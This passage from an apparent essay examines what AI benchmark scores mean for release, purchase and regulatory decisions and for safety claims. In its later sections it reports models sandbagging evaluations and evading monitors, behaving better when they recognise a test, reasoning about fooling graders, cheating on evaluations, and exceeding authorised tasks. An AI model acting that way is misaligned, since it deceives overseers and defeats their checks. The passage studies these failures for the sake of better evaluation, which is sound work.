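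The *Nature* paper tested how the grading might affect a developer's choices. It used a simple method to reduce false answers, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The test covered four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The table gives the average points per question.

| Model | Accuracy, without the check | Accuracy, with the check | One-point penalty, without the check | One-point penalty, with the check |
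|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for every model, and one who subtracts errors would adopt it for every model. This is good evidence that grading on accuracy alone gives developers a reason to keep a model that guesses, but it doesn't show how often they have acted on that reason.

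Some of the guessing must have other causes. Kalai and colleagues trace made-up facts to pretraining, where a model can't infer something like a birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They cite benchmarks as a reason why models still make up facts after further training. OpenAI also writes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

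The *Nature* researchers also told the models how the scoring worked. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A sensible response to the scoring rules therefore can't fully explain their guessing. They may have learned to guess in training, or they may be bad at judging what they know.

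Some models also guess much less than others. On SimpleQA, o4-mini guessed on 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on only 33%. The usual grading evidently doesn't force developers to build models that guess. But the incentive to guess may still be strong, since OpenAI says it works hard to reduce confident errors. To find out how much the grading matters, a developer could build two models the same way, except for choosing versions of one by accuracy and of the other by a score that penalizes wrong answers, and then compare how often they guess.

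### What rankings can still show

Benchmarks have still helped AI researchers make progress for decades. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, quoted by Quanta Magazine, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Part of his explanation is that a ranking can remain informative even after the scores behind it no longer mean what they seem to.

Suppose three models' accurate scores would be 60, 65 and 70, and training for the test adds ten points to each. The resulting scores of 70, 75 and 80 are too high but still rank the models correctly. The ranking changes only if some developers gain much more than others. If the weakest model gains 25 points and the others gain ten, it moves from last place to first.

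Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen, who also led the work on matching evidence to claims, tested this idea with ImageNet. Researchers had spent years improving their systems on it, so the best designs might have worked well only on that benchmark. Hardt and Salaudeen built a replacement, ImageNot, from web images in different categories. In his 2026 lecture *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen shows results for nine neural network designs, from the 2012 winner to much newer ones. Their ranking and relative improvements carried over to ImageNot. Years of competition on ImageNet had apparently produced designs that were better at classifying images in general.

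That is strong evidence that a benchmark's results can still be useful after models are trained for it. But Salaudeen limits the conclusion to comparisons of methods, where researchers can train each design on the same data. Companies now compare finished models, whose training data outsiders usually don't know. A high rank could come from a better design, more data or more practice on the test, so Salaudeen thinks today's rankings are hard to interpret. The mathematics rankings support this view, because they agreed only after the models had equal preparation.

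Even a reliable ranking isn't enough for every user. A researcher choosing between two designs may need to know only which is better, but a hospital needs to know how often a model gets a diagnosis wrong. xAI's limit on dishonesty also depended on the actual rate of dishonesty.

Shared benchmarks have other benefits. In his lecture, Salaudeen mentions "frictionless reproducibility", the ease with which researchers can check and build on each other's results when they share data, code and a way of scoring. Without a common test, every developer could choose one that suited its own model. The Apple study also found that selecting text to match a wide range of benchmarks improved results on benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. Some of that gain might come from similar question formats, but it suggests that using a wider range of benchmarks is a better response to narrow ones than abandoning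 benchmarks altogether.

### What this means for Cizek's separation

Cizek wants testers to establish what scores mean before asking whether to use them, and thinks consequences rarely affect that meaning, but in AI they routinely do. Cizek would accept the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena as evidence of what ArenaHard scores mean. If LMArena is right that a model can gain far more on ArenaHard than it would on the live site, training on Arena material weakens that evidence, even though the ArenaHard questions haven't changed. The score's meaning then depends on how developers used the site while building the model.

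The guessing example is similar. Suppose a model's score of 600 correctly measures what it knows. Its developer then notices that guessing raises scores and trains the model to guess, which raises its score to 700. The new score is still an accurate count of correct answers, but it overstates what the model knows by 100 points. This error arose because people used the benchmark to choose between models.

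Cizek has a good reply, which is that a cause is not the same as evidence. Competition may change what a score means, but testers can discover the change in ordinary ways, such as looking for test questions in the training data or comparing the score with results on another test. Song and colleagues didn't have to find anyone harmed by a contaminated score, and the Apple researchers could compare benchmark results without studying how their models were used. Cizek could add that a model trained for a test is a new kind of test taker, so testers should validate the scores again, and that what happens to customers still belongs under justification of use.

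The reply supports his distinction between two questions, but not his claim that the second is rarely relevant to the first. Testers can't choose the right check unless they know how developers have been using the scores. If a model has memorized the questions, testers need new ones. If a developer has entered 27 versions of a model, testers need new votes. If a developer has trained its model to guess, testers need to count the errors separately. They can't finish this work before anyone uses the benchmark, because developers build each new model after seeing how the last one scored.

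## How benchmark scores enter decisions on release, purchase and regulation

Anyone who acts on a benchmark score must decide what score is good enough. The score at which the decision changes is the cut-off, like the pass mark on a school test. It determines whether a company releases a model, a buyer keeps a product on the shortlist or a regulator leaves a developer alone. Developers who know the cut-off may train a model toward it, but a badly placed cut-off can do harm even if no one does this.

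### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a company tests 100 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. With a loose cut-off score, the company misses 2 of the dangerous systems and wrongly holds back 9 of the safe ones. With a strict cut-off, it misses only 1 dangerous system but wrongly holds back 27 safe ones.

The better choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful hold costs 1 unit and a miss costs C units, then

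total loss = C × (dangerous systems released) + (safe systems held back)

The company could also ignore the test and release everything or nothing. The table gives the total loss for each policy.

| Policy | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Loose cut-off | 29 | 109 | 209 |
| Strict cut-off | 37 | 77 | 127 |
| Hold everything back | 90 | 90 | 90 |

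Whether a test is good enough for a decision depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful hold. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the loose cut-off is best, and if it is 50 times as bad, the strict one is. The strict cut-off prevents one more miss but causes 18 more wrongful holds, so it is better than the loose one once a miss is more than 18 times as bad. Above 63 times, the test is no longer useful for the decision, and the company does best to hold everything back until it has a better one.

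The best cut-off also depends on the share of systems that are dangerous. Suppose only 1 system in 100 is dangerous and the test makes mistakes at the same rates as before. If a miss counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss is about 20 with the loose cut-off and 35 with the strict one, so the loose one is now better. A regulator who borrowed a cut-off from another industry could therefore choose the wrong one, even if each kind of mistake caused the same loss in both industries.

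The example fits Cizek's separation of meaning from use, because raising the penalty for a miss from 10 to 50 changes the right decision without changing what any system's score means. But the calculation requires the number of mistakes at each cut-off, and a tester who studied the scores without a decision in mind might never have counted them.

### Releasing a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

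In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target, given only a general goal. Neither condition is defined by a score, so someone has to judge whether the test results show that a model meets one of them.

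OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company judged its model GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

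The first condition requires a model to find unknown flaws, and even a perfect score on known ones doesn't show that it can. As a measure of Critical capability, ExploitBench therefore suffers from construct underrepresentation. Better evidence came from two flaws that nobody had reported, which Astra found and used while taking the newer test, and from assessments led by experts. In those assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also got from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

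Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Because of that doubt, the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This amounts to a strict cut-off, since uncertainty counted against the model. Such a cut-off makes sense if missing a Critical capability is much worse than a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and released Astra on September 3.

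The safeguards also involve cut-offs. In tests where people try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards might stop some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. OpenAI also warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. In the invented example's terms, the forbidden requests that get through are misses and the interruptions of legitimate work are wrongful holds. *Path to Astra* gives a rate for misses but none for wrongful holds, so readers can't judge whether the balance between them is right.

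Later that month, OpenAI scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

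This is good evidence that test results can stop a release even when a company has a product ready to sell. It is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI set the bar in the right place, because outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far the model fell short. By contrast, anyone could check xAI's old limit of 50% on MASK, but it depended on a single benchmark that undercounts lies.

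The standard a model must meet may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. By then, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

We will probably never know whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake. If a company releases a dangerous model, people may get hurt and somebody may trace the harm back to the model, but nobody uses a safe model that is held back, so there is little chance to learn that it was safe. We can count 27 safe systems among those held back in the invented example only because the numbers are made up. A real company can count some of the dangerous models it released but has to guess how many safe ones it held back.

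### Choosing a model to buy

Buyers seem to trust benchmarks less than the advertising suggests. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it accepted. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

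Researchers and people in product work differed over how much a good benchmark result mattered. In research, beating earlier models on a benchmark could be enough to count as success, and one team leader said a paper wouldn't get published without it. People in product work usually wanted more. A software developer had never seen anyone decide on a launch because of a benchmark, and a colleague in the field said it made him nervous when people tried. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

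Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and many of the interviewees built or studied models rather than buying them. They were also discussing the models and benchmarks of 2024.

More recently, in *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Even technical staff often didn't know the standard benchmarks and couldn't say what a given score would mean for their own project. They also said that seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model, even if another would do the job equally well and suit the city's values better.

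Picking the top scorer is the strictest possible cut-off because it rejects every model but one. It makes sense if the benchmark closely matches the job and the top model leads by a wide margin. If the lead is two points on a test of school subjects, a city could pay more for a model that doesn't write better letters.

Samson and colleagues therefore built an overview of more than 30 models that rates factual accuracy and honesty on a scale from 1 to 5 and also shows energy use, cost, bias and openness about training data. No model was best at everything. The coarse ratings discourage people from caring about tiny differences, but they also introduce new cut-offs, so two nearly identical models can receive a 3 and a 4.

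The overview also depends on whom the city asked. Six of the seven officials on its advisory board who answered a questionnaire gave inclusion the highest possible rating. In a survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factual accuracy came first by a wide margin, and inclusion and sustainability mattered much less. The researchers suggest that users may not yet be aware of the wider risks, but users may also know what they need the chatbot for. Either way, the two groups could reasonably buy different models based on the same scores.

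*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that banks use benchmarks for a first round of model selection. It ranks models separately for different parts of the business, and the rankings differ a lot from one part to another. If a model does well at managing IT but badly at regulation and compliance, the bank can pay for extra tests of compliance alone instead of a full evaluation.

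A bank can sensibly use an imperfect benchmark to choose which models to test further. If a bad model gets through this first round, the bank only has to run another test, as long as the later tests are good. But a good model that fails the first round is not considered again. Wrongful rejection is therefore the worse error, so the bank should use a loose cut-off. It would need a stricter one if it planned to buy without testing further.

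### When high scores don't help the user

Buyers have reason to want those further tests. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which was as accurate as it had been when researchers compared its answers with experts' labels.

Sometimes a model learns to detect something other than its intended target. One program that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays was spotting chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that bought the program to find patients who still needed treatment would have been relying on a feature that appears only after treatment has begun.

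A model can also be able to answer a question correctly and still not help the person asking it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with colleagues at the University of Oxford in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any other source they liked.

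When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The study is strong because participants were randomly assigned, so those who used a model differed from the others in health, education and carefulness only by chance. Part of the problem was that people left important symptoms out of their conversations with the model or didn't take up a correct suggestion. The usual medical benchmarks couldn't reveal this because they give the model all the relevant facts and grade its answer directly. The researchers also replaced the human users with simulated ones, but that didn't predict the failures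 either.

The participants in the Oxford trial were acting out scenarios, and someone who really had a frightening headache might describe it more carefully. The models are also old, and a newer one may ask better questions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and working methods that it tested. The same should apply to bad results, so the Oxford trial shows only that three particular models didn't help the public with these scenarios.

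The trial does not count against a medical benchmark if its scores are taken to show only that a model knows medicine, since the models did know most of the answers. But if a health service takes a score to mean that the model will help patients, the benchmark suffers from serious construct underrepresentation because it does not test how the model works with patients.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

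Lawmakers can't easily name a benchmark and a pass mark because their rules have to cover models that don't exist yet. The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids doing so. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and regulators may use benchmarks, among other methods, to assess those capabilities.

The Act sets only one numerical cut-off for capability, which is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. The law presumes that a model above the cut-off is in the higher category, though the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a model below the cut-off in that category after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input it handles and how many people and businesses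 use it.

The number of users makes sense as a criterion, even though it doesn't measure what a model can do, because it affects how much harm a missed flaw can cause. A dangerous flaw in a model with 100 million users will probably hurt more people than the same flaw in a model with 100 users.

Developers of models in the higher category have extra duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A benchmark result can therefore lead to these duties indirectly, by helping to put a model in that category. Benchmarks are also relevant to the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some that employers use to choose staff. Article 15(2) concerns ways of measuring the accuracy and robustness of these systems.

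Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models has only just begun. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on August 2, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. (Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU.) The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. It also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of these models in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

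Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone isn't enough, because developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. An inspector might confirm that a model passed a company's test without learning why the company chose that test or pass mark.

### The Commission researchers' warning

Before enforcement started, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* sorts the criticisms into nine groups, from poor documentation and commercial pressure to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It concludes that benchmarks are not currently fit to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want. The paper does not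 represent the Commission's views.

Several of the problems are worse for a regulator than for a researcher. For example, if a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brings extra duties, a developer might make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when instructed to do this, did worse on questions about dangerous capabilities but kept up their scores on harmless ones.

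Newer models may be better at hiding underperformance on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company deliberately pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without detection. That doesn't mean any developer has cheated a regulator this way. But regulators also have to worry about scores that are too low, which the usual checks for score inflation aren't designed to catch.

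Some evaluations also take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have released another model. Once the leading models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is the most capable. This makes it harder to apply Article 51, which defines its category by comparison with the most advanced models. Being well known does not make a benchmark suitable for regulation. Eriksson and colleagues warn that a benchmark may be widely cited because its makers introduced it with a popular model, or because it is useful for studying methods.

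Benchmark results are also hard to check. The review cites a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, of which only four came with the programs needed to reproduce the results, and no more than ten involved repeated tests or reported statistical significance. Eriksson and colleagues want a standard way of judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a particular use, rather than one official set of benchmarks. This is close to the 2014 *Standards*' approach to educational tests.

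The review is a good catalog of what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't show how often it does. The researchers started from one well-known critical article and followed its references and citations, keeping only work that was mainly about the faults of benchmarks and leaving out most papers that introduce or apply one. The review is therefore useful for improving benchmarks, but it doesn't show that people should use something else instead.

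### Would decisions without benchmarks be worse?

The obvious reply to all of these criticisms is that people have to choose somehow. Without benchmarks, a city might buy from the most famous company or the one with the best salesperson. The EU's cut-off for computation doesn't need a benchmark, but it has faults too. It is based on the computation used to train a model rather than on what the model can do, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers have found ways to get more capability from less computation. A regulator who relied on this cut-off and ignored test results might miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train.

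The reply is strongest against people who would drop benchmarks without replacing them, and weaker where a better test is affordable. The Oxford researchers recommended testing models with real users before offering them to the public. A hospital may therefore be choosing between a published score and a small trial of its own, and the trial might be worth the money even if the score is better than nothing.

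Claims about whether people choose better AI tools when they rely on benchmark scores rest mostly on argument so far, because the existing experiments compare something else. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews controlled trials of AI tools that help people write software, take medical notes and make clinical decisions. Such trials can show whether people do better with an AI tool than without one, but they don't compare ways of choosing a tool.

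To find out whether benchmark scores help buyers choose a better model, researchers would have to compare ways of choosing. Suppose several hundred town councils each want a model to summarize letters from residents. Researchers could give every council prices and product descriptions, and give benchmark scores to only some of them, chosen at random. A third group could also try each model on 50 of their own letters. Six months later, judges who didn't know which group a council was in would check its summaries for errors.

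The random assignment is essential because councils that already look at benchmarks may be more careful in other ways, so comparing them with the rest would mislead. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) faced a similar problem in a randomized study of 101 doctors working with and without AI help. It also compared answers by whether the doctors had actually used AI, but it treats that comparison as exploratory because a doctor's skill and the difficulty of the case could affect both the use of AI and the quality of the answer.

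*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the same quality standards for every group and checking that the control group didn't use what was being tested, which would also apply here. The check would be hard because any council can look up benchmark scores online. If 60% of councils choose a satisfactory model without the scores and 75% do with them, researchers would need about 150 councils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study that large would be beyond a single city, though a national government could organize it.

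Nobody could ethically run the same experiment on release decisions, because it would mean releasing potentially dangerous models at random. Before each release, a company could instead separately record what its benchmarks and its expert testers predict, then compare both predictions with the problems that appear. It would also have to keep testing the models it holds back in closed conditions, or it would find out only about the models it was wrong to release and not those it was wrong to hold back.

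## How benchmark scores support claims about safety

A company that releases a model usually tells the public how safe it is, and often supports the claim with benchmark scores. xAI did this when it listed MASK, the honesty test, among its measures for loss of control. People who wrongly believe a model is safe may not find out until it does serious harm, whereas a city that buys a mediocre model to write its letters will notice when the letters are bad.

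### From a score to "safe"

Kane's chain of claims for a state mathematics test has a close counterpart here. To get from a low dishonesty rate on MASK to the conclusion that a model is safe, someone has to assume all of the following:

1. **Grading:** the benchmark counted the model's lies correctly.
2. **Generalization:** the model would lie about as often on other questions of the same kind.
3. **Behavior in use:** the model lies no more often at work than in a test.
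4. **Relevance:** people can more easily keep control of a model that lies less.
5. **Coverage:** the model has no other serious danger that an honesty test would miss.
6. **Tolerance:** the remaining lies do little enough harm to accept.

Under Messick's limiting rule, harm counts against the score if the assumption about grading, generalization or behavior in use is false, but not if the company misjudged what to tolerate. Whether a benchmark covers enough depends on what the company claims. MASK doesn't test hacking skill, which is fine for a test of honesty but would be construct underrepresentation if the company presented MASK as a test of safety.

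Even a perfect score doesn't determine what failure rate is tolerable. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 questions on a test (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). So if a model passes them all, the tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. With a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. A company could accept that many white lies about people's poems, but not that many working recipes for a nerve agent.

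### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark labeled "safety" can still mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out most:

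capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

The researchers then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

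In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If four models keep the same order except that two neighbors swap places, the correlation is 0.8.

Higher scores mean safer behavior in every row of this selection from their results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
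|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
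| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its scores on them just by building a larger model. Larger models did worse on some other tests, which had negative correlations. For example, they agreed with users more, even though they knew more about right and wrong.

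The study established that "safety" scores can rise without any work on safety, but it is weaker evidence about what each benchmark measures. Older children are taller and read better, but a reading test doesn't measure height. Similarly, more capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA is accurate and the only dispute is whether a company deserves special credit for the improvement. The models also ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to much larger ones such as Mixtral 8x22B, and the correlations could be weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

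The clearest case of a faulty interpretation concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up two things, and lower totals are better:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time and always says it is certain. It is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score of 0.05. In the study, models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

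Ren and colleagues say the Brier score can still be used to compare ways of calibrating a single model, because accuracy then stays much the same. It misleads when people use it to compare different models. They doubt that instructions from a benchmark's makers would prevent such misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ, for instance, includes questions that its makers presented as a check on ordinary comprehension, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues would rather design benchmarks so that greater capability alone can't raise the score.

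### When tests of the same quality disagree

*Safetywashing* compared safety benchmarks with capability, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also compares them with each other. Its researchers ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. If two benchmarks both measure refusal of harmful requests, they should rank the models similarly.

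Correlations between tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content varied widely and were frequently near or below zero. A company could truthfully say that its model leads on a refusal benchmark even if the model does badly on another safety benchmark.

That doesn't prove that any of these tests is faulty. The researchers compare them with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bias may be similar, since a model that treats women fairly may still treat old people unfairly. If so, a good result on one bias benchmark is weak evidence about bias in general, and a company that claims otherwise is overstating the result.

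Tests agreed partly because they shared a format. In a statistical analysis of three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same thing did. When the researchers divided the tests into only two groups, those judged by an AI model and all others, measuring the same thing no longer predicted agreement. Two safety tests may therefore agree partly because AI judges favor the same kinds of answer, which is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

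In another check, they took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of some other quality, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with tests of the quality in its label. For accuracy on BBQ, the difference between the reasoning and bias averages was 0.15, with a margin from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ measured reasoning more than bias.

One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing what the text leaves out, so better reasoning can raise BBQ accuracy without reducing bias. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for new models. If better reasoning raises a hiring assistant's BBQ accuracy, and a company releases it because of that increase, Messick's rule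 counts the harm against the score if the assistant then favors men.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for such mixtures inside a benchmark, question by question. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test takers. With two qualities, a standard version of the formula is

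P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aS + bR − d))

S is a model's safety, R is its reasoning ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a and b are how much safety and reasoning, respectively, matter for that question. In an invented example, a question has a = 0.2, b = 1.5 and d = 0. A model with average safety and reasoning (S = 0 and R = 0) succeeds half the time. Raising its safety by one unit increases its chance of success to 55%, but raising its reasoning by one unit instead increases it to 82%, so the question mostly tests reasoning, even if the benchmark is named for safety.

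Ai2 used a program to analyze 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was for. The program found two main qualities each time, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ again fell mostly under reasoning. HarmBench's ordinary requests, such as writing an email to steal bank details, fell under safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less related to it.

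WildJailbreak, another benchmark, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Success on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, and success on the harmless ones with reasoning. Suppose one model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and answers 60% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 60% and answers 90%. If the benchmark has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, both models score 75%. A bank worried about fraud and a doctor who needs answers about poisons should not treat the two models as equivalent.

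Ai2 found a single safety quality while the 56-benchmark study found much disagreement, probably because they used different tests. Many of Ai2's ten safety benchmarks are about harmful requests, whereas the larger study also covered ethics and privacy, among other things. Ai2 also interpreted the quality it found as "safety", but a general readiness to refuse might produce much of the same pattern.

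### Models that recognize a test

A speed camera can measure a passing car perfectly and still say little about a driver who slows down only for cameras. The same problem arises if a model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves better then. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the test questions:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

If a model lies 2% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and it recognizes 75% of a benchmark's questions as test questions, the benchmark will measure a lying rate of 6.5%. If the next version behaves the same way but recognizes 95% of the questions, the measured rate will be 2.9%. The company would report that lying had fallen by more than half, although the model would still lie to users 20% of the time.

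More capable models are presumably better at detecting tests, so greater capability could be mistaken for greater safety in this way too. Under Messick's rule, this is a fault in the test, because it leaves out how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Evidence that a model recognizes tests isn't enough to show that its benchmark score is misleading, because the model may behave the same way when it isn't being tested. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that claims about test awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. They also describe experiments that compare a model's behavior when it has reason to think it is being monitored with its behavior when it doesn't. As long as the model believes the setup, this comparison shows how much recognition changes its behavior.

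There is good evidence that models take into account how people grade them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AI agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It cites a March 2026 Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for such remarks, but finding none proves little. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a study of 13 models quoted by MIRI, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale and the rest did not.

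Cheating also distorts capability tests, usually in the other direction. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, models had to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules. Stealing the hidden text may make a model look better at the intended kind of hacking than it is. A model can also look less dangerous than it is by underperforming on purpose, which OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra could do undetected. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell whether the model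 inflated it by cheating or lowered it deliberately.

### What people do with safety claims

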